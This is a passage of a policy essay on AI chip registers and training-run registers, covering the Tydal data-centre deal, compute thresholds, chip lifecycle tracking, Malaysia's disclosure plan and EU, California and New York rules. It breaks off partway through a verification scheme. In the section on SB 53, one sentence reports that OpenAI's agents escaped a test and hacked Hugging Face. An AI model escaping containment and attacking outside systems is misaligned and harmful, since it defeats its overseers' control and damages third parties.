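# Registries for AI chips and training runs, and whom they can bind

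## Who controls a chip, and what it means for a register to bind them

A chip register records individual AI chips, their owners and their locations, and is updated at each transfer. A training-run register lists large AI training runs that developers or cloud providers must declare to an authority. Policy researchers began proposing such registers in the early 2020s. The most capable AI systems need very large stocks of specialised chips, so a government that knew who had the chips would know roughly who could build such a system. The two registers are often proposed together. In about 2023, the magazine Asterisk published a scheme under which anyone with a large number of chips would "preregister" training runs, probably with the same body that kept the chip register.

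However, a register is only a record. Whether a chip runs, and what it runs, depends on people or companies that the register may not name: the firm that houses the chip, a customer who rents it from another country, and the manufacturer whose software it needs to start. We call their power over the chip practical control, or "control" for short. In a large data centre, several companies share control.

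### A cluster in Norway

The arrangements for a data centre at Tydal, in central Norway, show how companies divide control. The site belongs to Bitdeer, a bitcoin-mining company. Bitdeer's subsidiary Tydal Data Center AS signed a 16-year lease with Volta Tydal AS, a subsidiary of the cloud start-up Volta (w.media, *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center*, 2026). Lowenstein Sandler, Bitdeer's law firm on the deal, describes it as a colocation lease, meaning that the tenant puts its own machines in another company's building. Volta will rent the computing capacity to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, under an agreement that Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*, puts at six years and $10 billion. The chips come from Nvidia, which is also an investor in Volta, and the handover of the site runs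 in two phases through March 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*.

In mid-October 2026 JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sold $5 billion of debt for the project. According to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors*, $1.3 billion of it will cover lease payments and a $3.7 billion “chip loan” will buy about 36,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells). The article does not name the company that will own the GPUs or describe the lenders' collateral.

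Other deals of this kind put the borrowing in a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold one project's assets and debts, and give the lenders a security interest, the right to take the chips if the borrower defaults. Nscale (2026), a cloud firm based in Europe, announced a secured loan of up to $1.85 billion for GPU systems in Texas through a company called Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC. Earlier in the year, Nscale signed a $1.4 billion loan “backed by GPUs” for clusters in four European countries. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Anthropic's purchase of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, also runs through a special-purpose company with the equipment as collateral. If Volta follows this pattern, six parties will have some power over the Tydal chips.

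| Party | Relation to the chips | What the party can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose company | Legal title | Whether to sell them, within the terms of the loan |
| Lenders | Security interest | Whether to seize and resell them after a default |
| Bitdeer's subsidiary | Host | Power, cooling and entry to the building |
| Volta | Holder and operator | Which customer gets which chips |
| Anthropic | Remote use | Which programs run on them |
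| Nvidia | Signing keys | Which firmware they accept |

Legal title gives less practical control than its place at the top of the table suggests. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal in which another company buys the chips and SpaceX pays quarterly to use them. The lenders fear that SpaceX could launch the chips into orbit. The owner would still hold title and the lenders would still have their claim, but nobody could repossess the chips.

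Possession is a cruder but stronger power, since a holder can unplug a chip or carry it away. At Tydal, possession has two layers. Volta's machines will stand in Bitdeer's building and draw power through Bitdeer's connections, so Bitdeer will be able to stop them without owning any. Hosts also tend to have the smaller investment. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, puts the cost of an AI data centre at $8–14 million per megawatt for the shell alone and $21–31 million with chips and servers.

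Anthropic can decide nearly everything the hardware computes without touching it. A chip register that lists only owners and locations would not record such a remote user. Tom's Hardware reported a similar plan in Malaysia, where a local firm, Aolani Cloud, would own and operate 500 racks of 72 Nvidia chips each, again 36,000 in all, for use by ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Nvidia considered this lawful as long as the cluster itself complied with US export controls. A register entry with a Malaysian owner and address would be accurate but would not mention ByteDance.

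Nvidia itself keeps some control over its data-centre GPUs, because they load firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip, only if Nvidia has signed it with a private key. An owner or tenant therefore cannot simply substitute their own. This control is limited for now, since a chip with valid firmware keeps running it whatever Nvidia later decides. It would become broad if the firmware needed new permission from Nvidia every few weeks.

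These powers also end at different times. Anthropic's agreement lasts six years, but Volta cannot leave its lease before year ten. Stanciuc expects any lender to ask about this mismatch first. After year six, a different customer may decide what the chips compute, and a register of owners and locations would not show the change.

### Measuring chips and training runs

An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator that is the field's standard point of comparison, has 80 billion transistors (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Asterisk estimates that training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, probably cost $4 million to $12 million at the time.

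The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) it performs. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have “high impact capabilities”, and its developer takes on extra duties.

Chips need a measure of speed instead. US export controls use total processing performance, or TPP, which for a typical accelerator comes to

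TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second at its peak, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It runs twice as fast with eight-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. A manufacturer therefore cannot change a chip's TPP merely by quoting its speed at a different precision.

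Analysts convert a whole site's mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts one Malaysian data centre at about 584,000.

Suppose that 36,000 H100s run at 40% of their peak, a plausible rate for a large training run. Each performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they perform 36,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹. At that rate, they pass the EU threshold after some 700,000 seconds, or about eight days. The Tydal chips are newer and faster and would take less time. But an inventory of the building could not show whether the chips spent those eight days on one large model or a thousand small jobs, which is why proposals for chip registers so often come with a second register for training runs.

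### Four senses of “bind”

Suppose a law requires notice to an authority before any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Whether a register “binds” the companies at Tydal to that law depends on which of four things the word means.

In the simplest sense, binding someone means placing a duty on them. The law can oblige Anthropic to declare its training run, or Volta to report a customer who uses enough chips for long enough. Duties are enforced through penalties, so they bind only those whom some state can punish. Norway can enforce its law against the local subsidiaries of Bitdeer and Volta, and the United States can do so against Anthropic and Nvidia, but neither government can easily reach all six parties.

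A register can also bind developers in the sense that a breach is discovered, which requires checking the figure they declare against another source. Ansari finds that the compute rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. If a developer leaves a run out of such a register, only outside evidence can reveal the omission, such as a cloud provider's billing records or readings from a power meter.

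Binding can also mean, more strictly, making a breach impossible. A chip might stop after a set number of operations unless it receives a signed permission. The register would then be the list used to issue permissions, and the power to bind would lie with whoever held the signing keys. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and counts both technical constraints and penalties as enforcement. It is better to separate the two when asking whom a scheme reaches, because a fine requires a defendant within the jurisdiction, while a built-in limit stays with the chip and applies even to a smuggler beyond the reach of the courts. Such a limit would require on-chip metering, which Ansari classes as still needing research and development.

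The remaining sense of "bind" comes from property law, and Ansari's three functions do not cover it. It means to give someone a claim that holds against third parties. Suppose the owner of the Tydal chips sells some of them to a buyer who has never heard of the chip loan. The loan contract binds only those who signed it, but a registered security interest can also bind the buyer, allowing the lenders to take the chips. Such a claim has no bearing on what the chips compute, so a lender with a perfect claim to 36,000 GPUs may not know that an undeclared training run is under way on them.

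### Registers that inform and registers that rank

Most proposals for AI chips describe a regulatory register, which records who has what for an authority but does not improve anyone's legal position. A property register, by contrast, ranks claims. When two creditors claim the same machine, the entries help decide who comes first, under detailed rules in lending law.

A company that declares its chips to a regulator gains little beyond avoiding a penalty, and if the chips are illegal, it has a strong reason not to declare them. A lender, by contrast, files for its own benefit, because an unregistered claim may lose to a registered one. It also wants the filing to describe exactly what it could seize.

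Two discoveries in China illustrate the effect. Reuters found up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million in dozens of filings in a central-bank registry of equipment that secures loans and other financing, according to Business Standard's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 million in AI servers in China*. Bloomberg found loan documents showing that a rack of advanced Nvidia chips in Shanghai was collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), according to Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*. US rules bar the export of such racks to China without a licence, so hardly anyone would volunteer a rack's serial number to an export regulator. *The Serial Number*, by Berlinski, reports that the borrower still put it on the loan application.

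Such records give regulators only patchy information, though. They cover only equipment that someone has borrowed against or leased, and the entries Reuters examined do not show whether the servers contained prohibited chips or how they entered the country.

Registers also differ in how an entry affects the right it describes. Britain's vehicle register only records a car's "registered keeper", who need not be the owner, and a buyer can own a car before the paperwork arrives. In England and Wales, registering land creates the right, so a buyer who has paid and moved in does not have legal title until the Land Registry enters the change. With security interests, the agreement between borrower and lender commonly creates the interest, and registration makes it enforceable against third parties.

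Asterisk cites registers of cars, company shares and fissile material as precedents for a chip register. All three show that record-keeping on this scale is feasible, but their legal effects have little in common. Accounts of fissile material inform inspectors. The car register identifies a person the police can write to. In English company law, a buyer of shares becomes a member of the company only when entered in its register. A chip register could copy any of these. The one Asterisk describes is a list of serial numbers and owners, updated at each sale, and it would only be a record unless a statute gave its entries further legal force.

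A legislature could give a chip register legal force by providing that no sale of an accelerator passes title until the register shows it. Banks and established cloud firms would then insist on registration, since they need title that a court will uphold. A smuggler's customer would lack title but could still use the chips. Land registers don't have this problem, because land can't be moved and a court can send officers to it.

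### Why hardware attracts registers

Computing hardware is far easier to register than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical objects that people can count and inspect, and Asterisk reported that fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make advanced ones. Manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. Ansari gives the usual argument that compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power, excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell, and quantifiable, because it can be measured in FLOP.

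Data and algorithms lack these properties. Anyone with access to a dataset or code can copy it in minutes, without a factory. A register entry would describe only one of an unknown number of copies, and no supplier could prevent further copies.

All three properties belong to the chips, however, and knowing about the chips does not always reveal who is behind them. Epoch AI used satellite and drone images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and data on chips to study the Malaysian site. It estimated a computing load of 473 megawatts and a capital cost of $17.9 billion, but it lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

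## Registering chips from fabrication to destruction

A chip register starts with an entry made for each chip at the factory, and it stays accurate only if somebody reports every later change. A chip may pass through a packaging plant, a server assembler, a cloud company, a second-hand dealer and a recycler, often in different countries. Each of them would have to report to the register, and the authority running it would need a way to catch false reports.

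### From a list for inspectors to a treaty register

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a system for enforcing rules on AI training. Chips would log traces of the models they trained, and inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips drawn from the directory. The directory had to be complete, because otherwise a developer could train a forbidden model on a secret stockpile of chips that inspectors would never sample. Shavit wanted an international consortium of governments to track each wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, until the finished chips reached their owners. If any went missing on the way, the most recent holder would be responsible.

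Later that year, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, applied the idea to export controls. It was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces the controls, had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. Fist and Grunewald suggested that it collect this data as a condition of export licences it would normally grant. This would reach foreign buyers without a treaty, because they need the licences, but the register would not include chips sold within the United States.

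Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the location and computing power of large computing clusters, but not individual chips. Ansari gives the threshold as fast networking plus 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about the capacity of 100,000 H100s at sixteen-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an international register in which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a cutting-edge chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the task among several registers. One would list chips with their owners and locations, and another would list the factories that make them. A third would list data centres, including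 those that could install AI chips but have none yet, so it would reach hosts as well as chip owners. It might cover any site that draws more than one megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s, which would mean thousands or tens of thousands of buildings. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the chip and data-centre registers within a year, given political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

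More recent designs add detail on custody and checking. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would add random audits and, like Shavit, make the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would log each chip's owners, transfers and declared use. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory output logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives another reason to count chips. A developer might spread a training run over many small sites to escape notice, but this is less efficient than using one cluster and so takes more chips in total.

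In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found a register of chip locations in seven. They count the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues as the exception, although it also describes a central database of owners and locations. Ansari rates a register that tracks chips from fabrication to destruction as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

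### The entries for one chip

The table combines the reports that these proposals call for with the commercial records that usually accompany each event.

| Event | Who reports | What the entry records | What can corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Chip factory | Wafer and chip identifiers | Production logs, inspectors |
| Packaging | Packaging plant | Finished chips and rejects | Deliveries of wafers and memory |
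| First sale | Manufacturer and buyer | Model, owner, delivery address | Invoices, customs papers |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | New owner and location | The other party's report, loan filings |
| Rental | Cloud provider, if a rule requires it | Customer and number of chips | Billing records |
| Repair | Owner and repairer | Chip removed and chip installed | Warranty records |
| Failure | Owner | Date and fault | Failure rates at similar sites |
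| Destruction | Owner and recycler | Identifier and method | The recycler's report, a witness |

The whole sequence depends on an identifier that a dishonest owner cannot copy. Printed serial numbers are enough for honest record-keeping, but Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand an adversary. A private key stored inside the chip is stronger, because it lets the chip produce signatures that no other chip can. Another stronger option is a "physically unclonable function", a circuit whose output identifies the chip because it depends on tiny random variations in manufacturing. Nvidia's H100 already contains a private key, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-equipped state.

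The packaging plant cuts the wafer into separate chips and mounts each one with its memory. The register has to account for the chips that fail testing at this stage, or a plant could write off a good chip and sell it privately. Shavit wanted secure transport between wafer factories and packaging plants because the packaging plants are less concentrated.

A chip's first buyer may never use it. Epoch AI explains that chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a company that assembles servers. A register based only on the manufacturer's sales would then list the assembler, even after the chip was running in someone else's data centre.

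The buyer and seller should each report a resale, and a mismatch would alert the authority. If neither reports it, the register still lists the seller as the holder. Shavit and Belfield therefore hold the latest recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, which gives a seller a reason to report the sale and check the buyer. The rule works well on an established cloud company, which expects to buy more chips, but has little effect on a shell company set up to receive a single shipment, which can dissolve before anyone asks where the chips went.

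Renting out a chip doesn't change its owner or location, so the rental needs a separate report. Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud providers identify their customers and report large uses of computing power.

Failures are harder to check, because often only the owner sees them. CNAS estimated that about 5% of Nvidia's A100 chips, an older line of accelerators, fail each year under heavy use. It assumed that chips in real data centres fail at about five times the manufacturer's rated rate, as they had on an earlier supercomputer. At that rate, a site with 36,000 chips would report about 1,800 failures a year, and the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would produce about a million.

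An owner could report a working chip as dead and then sell it. Inspectors who draw their samples from the register would never pick that chip again. Shavit proposes investigating any owner who reports the loss or destruction of many chips, and an authority could also compare failure rates for the same model at different sites. But small exaggerations would be hard to detect and could add up. Overstating the annual failure rate by one percentage point across 20 million chips would hide 200,000 chips a year.

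Data centres routinely replace faulty chips, and the register needs to record both the chip removed and the chip installed. If it records only the replacement, the old chip stays listed at a site it has left, and it may later return to service somewhere else.

The proposals give little detail on destruction. CNAS would have owners report it, but a report alone would not prove that a chip had been destroyed. A stricter rule could require owners to hand dead chips to a licensed recycler, who would check each identifier and file a separate report before shredding them. But a dead chip may be unable to sign a message with its private key, in which case the recycler would have to rely on the printed number, the easiest identifier to forge.

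### Why new chips are easier to register

New accelerators depend on very few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the logic and feeds it data, comes only from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the two, with no rival of comparable scale. An authority with the cooperation of these four companies and their governments could register most new accelerators before anyone bought them.

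These suppliers' reports can also serve as checks on each other. Suppose a chip needs five stacks of memory, and memory makers report delivering five million stacks to a packaging plant. If the plant declares only 900,000 finished chips, it must account for the other 500,000 stacks. They may be in storage, in rejected chips, or in 100,000 chips that the plant did not declare. Sastry and colleagues call such unregistered chips "ghost chips". They think established factories are unlikely to make them, and suggest instruments on production lines and checks on purchases of materials as safeguards.

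China would be the main gap in a register run by Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, because Chinese producers could not be counted on to report to it. Measured by rated speed, Huawei's chips now supply more of China's AI computing power than those of Nvidia, the former leader, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Chips already in use are much harder to register. A manufacturer knows who bought them first but may not know who has them now. The current owners would have to declare their chips, and inspectors would have to count them. When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of such chips, many without the security features his scheme required. He expected them to matter less as faster chips arrived. But the unregistered stock has grown since then, and it grows every year without a register. Scher and Thiergart expect that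 even if all new chips had better identifiers, those chips would take more than a year to make up most of the world's computing power.

### Who owns the chips already sold

Public information can already identify the owners of most chips, at least roughly. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset of estimated sales and purchases. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to an owning company. That leaves 4.5 million, or 22%:

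| Group | Chips (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

A chip can be "untraced" even if it is in a well-known data centre. Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers into a single category because it has not yet estimated their separate shares. The other untraced owners include smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, government-backed projects, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Epoch AI's examples include CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity.

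Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Those would still fill about 28 sites with 36,000 chips each, though nothing suggests that a single owner has them all.

A chip traced to a buyer may also no longer be there. Epoch AI estimates total sales and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, rather than following serial numbers. Its estimate could therefore still credit the first buyer with chips that the buyer had secretly resold. The ownership figures also leave out chips smuggled into China. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024. A register with reliable transfer reports would narrow that range.

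Concentrated ownership makes reporting practical, because five companies could file the entries for most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The 71% includes chips that cloud customers use, because all five companies except Meta rent out large amounts of computing power and Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company.

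### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of AI chips when they wrote in 2024. Governments have since moved towards it. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would let the Secretary of Commerce verify the location and ownership of exported chips. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the bill went forward to a full House vote in March 2026. Malaysia, which receives many of these chips, is planning disclosure rules for its data centres.

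The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described the Malaysian plan on 12 November 2026. Companies that want to build data centres would disclose who operates them, where they are and how many GPUs they bring into the country, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that operators would also report their power use and their largest cloud customers, and that oversight would continue throughout a site's life. A count taken only at import would not detect a practice Johari acknowledged, in which some companies rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad.

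Power readings could reveal a nearly empty building, but they cannot count chips. Tom's Hardware lists the rated power of Nvidia's H100 as 700 watts and that of its newer B200 as 1,000 watts. At those ratings, 36,000 H100s draw the same 25.2 megawatts as 25,200 B200s. Real chips often draw less than their rating, and the servers, networks and cooling around them also use power. Imported chips may also wait for months before anyone switches them on.

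The plan's value as a register will depend on whether operators must report models and serial numbers and whether officials will inspect sites, neither of which Johari has specified. If operators report only totals, one could export 1,000 new GPUs, replace them with 1,000 older ones and report the same number. The duty will also cover only GPUs that are subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). That scope suits a policy against smuggling, but it could leave chips from Chinese suppliers out of a general record of who could train powerful AI.

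Data centres may also lack the information the government wants. In late November, the trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' China-based customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because nobody had previously required operators to disclose their clients, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He said colocation companies may also not know who ultimately uses the chips. A disclosure law can override a confidentiality agreement, but a host still cannot report users it does not know. The government expects to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

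### Cost, secrecy and theft

The cost to governments looks small. CNAS estimated in 2023 that a pilot register with some inspections would cost less than $1 million, and a full programme with 500 inspections a year about $10.9 million, mostly for 33 staff. It recommended inspecting one chip in every 2,000 each year, at about $200 per inspection. At that rate, all 20.2 million frontier chips would need about 10,100 inspections a year, and the programme would cost $12.8 million in total. That is 64 cents per chip, compared with the $40,000 price CNAS assumed for each one.

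These figures leave out the owners' own record-keeping. Shavit replies that data-centre operators buy most of these chips and are well placed to track them. CNAS would exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer from inspection, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. A smuggler would need 1,250 exempt purchases to collect 10,000 chips, which is slow but possible with enough front companies. The register should therefore record small purchases even if inspectors ignore them.

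Confidentiality is a more serious concern. Competitors can get a good idea of a company's plans from the number of chips it buys, and a register would hold this information for the whole industry. Sastry and colleagues warn that a similar collection of data on the use of computing power would attract both commercial and government spies. An official who left the regulator for a rival firm could also take valuable knowledge along.

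One remedy is to let owners file their lists in encrypted form, an approach nuclear arms-control researchers have studied for treaty declarations. Owners cannot change a list after filing it, and inspectors open only the parts they choose to check. This protects most of the data but prevents the authority from routinely comparing a buyer's report with the seller's. Ordinary confidentiality rules are probably better for a domestic register, since companies already give tax authorities sensitive information. Rival states have more reason to accept the loss of cross-checking.

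Sastry and colleagues also ask how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse a register. They reply that governments already track many transactions, such as cash payments above $10,000, which American businesses must report. A register could leave out consumer hardware and cover only chips or quantities that matter for large-scale AI.

A leaked list of addresses could also help thieves, since a few servers full of accelerators are worth more than a house and fit in a van. The leak would add little risk for the largest data centres, which have guards and are already visible in satellite images, but smaller sites are more exposed. The register could list each smaller site by a code and a country, and leave the exact address with the host until an inspector needs it.

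## Registering training runs

Entries in a training-run register are harder to check than those in a chip register, because a finished run leaves only files and logs, and the developer who declares the run usually also calculates its size.

### Sizing a run

A language model consists largely of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

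total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Meta reported about 30.8 million H100-hours for the same model. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so this method gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% more than the formula. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them.

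The two figures would agree if the chips had averaged 35% of their peak instead of 40%. A regulator who does not know the true rate has to tolerate differences of this size, and a developer near a threshold could use that tolerance to under-report its compute. For example, a developer that used 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP and declared 10% less would fall just below 10²⁶.

Both methods also need details that may be known only to the developer. The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token, counting them all would overstate the run's compute 20-fold. The hardware method depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and an inspector who mistook eight-bit arithmetic for sixteen-bit would be off by a factor of two.

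Registration rules must also specify which computation to include. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount used for training, and one of its recitals extends this to activities that improve the model's capabilities before deployment. Developers use a growing share of their computing power after the main run, on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards good results. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this share was about 20% for DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They would count all computation that directly contributes to a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions.

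Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a large model that it never releases, then 4 × 10²⁵ on a smaller one that learns from the first model's answers. Each is below a threshold of 10²⁶, but together they total 1.2 × 10²⁶. If a rule ignores the first model, developers have an incentive to split their training this way. Erben and colleagues expect any fixed definition to encourage designs that meet its wording but not its purpose.

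### Who must declare what

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model above the 10²⁵ threshold counts by default as posing systemic risk. Article 52 requires its provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider can argue that the model poses no such risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it must publish and update a list of all models classified this way.

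The timing of the notice depends on when a developer "knows" that a run will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers usually have enough certainty one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. With two weeks to file, the notice could arrive from a week before the run starts to a week after. On 36,000 H100s, a run passes 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight days, so a notice lawfully filed a week after the start might reach Brussels when the run had nearly crossed the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest a first notice when the developer commits the chips, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final.

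California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties. All developers of these models must publish a report on each new model before offering it to others and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and send the office assessments of catastrophic risk.

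None of these duties requires a developer to announce the start of a training run. The state may first hear of a model from the report that accompanies its release or from an incident, and the definition of an incident is narrow. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

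Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Large developers must also file a statement about themselves and their owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

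| Law | Who files | What the filing covers | When | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP | The model | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing it will | European Commission |
| SB 53 | Developer of a model above 10²⁶ | The model | By the time of release | The public |
| SB 53 | Same developer | Critical safety incidents | Usually within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
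| SB 53 | Same developer, if its revenue exceeds $500 million | Risks from internal use of its models | Every three months, unless agreed otherwise | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Large developer of a model above 10²⁶ | The company and its owners | From January 2027 | Department of Financial Services |

Only the EU and New York schemes produce something like a register. The EU's is a list of models, compiled from notices that may arrive before training starts, while New York's is a list of companies. SB 53 mainly requires publication, along with reports that allow the state to follow up. The EU list does not cover models that never reach the European market, because the Act's duties fall on providers who place a model there. A company that trained a very large model in Texas for its own use there would not have to notify the Commission.

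The United States came closest to a true register of runs under Executive Order 14110. The order covered large computing clusters and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report quarterly on runs above 10²⁶ operations that they had under way or planned to start within six months. The proposal had not become a final rule when President Trump revoked the order.

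### The 2026 proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act has been public the longest. As introduced in July, it would require companies training the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo independent review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The requirements would vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it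 posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The July version would also have replaced state frontier-safety laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would have a reliable list of released models because companies could not lawfully skip the application. However, a company could apply just before release, after training had ended. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could observe training runs in progress. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

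California may register training runs sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state has also passed a law creating a registry of AI auditors, which it will have before it has a registry of training runs.

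### Confirming a declared run

Erben and colleagues divide verification into confirming that a declared run was as large as the developer stated and showing that there are no undeclared runs.

Comparing the parameter and hardware estimates helps with the first problem, but it mainly catches mistakes and careless lies. A developer who understates both the tokens and the chip-hours by the same proportion will file two estimates that agree. An inspector therefore needs evidence that the developer did not write, or a test that a false account would fail.

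Shavit designed such a test in 2023. It relies on weights, which are the values of a model's parameters at a given moment. Training changes them in many small steps, and each step depends on the weights before it and on the data used. The scheme works as follows:

1. While a chip is training a model, its firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a hash of them, a short fingerprint that would change if the weights did.
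2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the code, the settings, the training data in order and full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the chip register and read their stored fingerprints.
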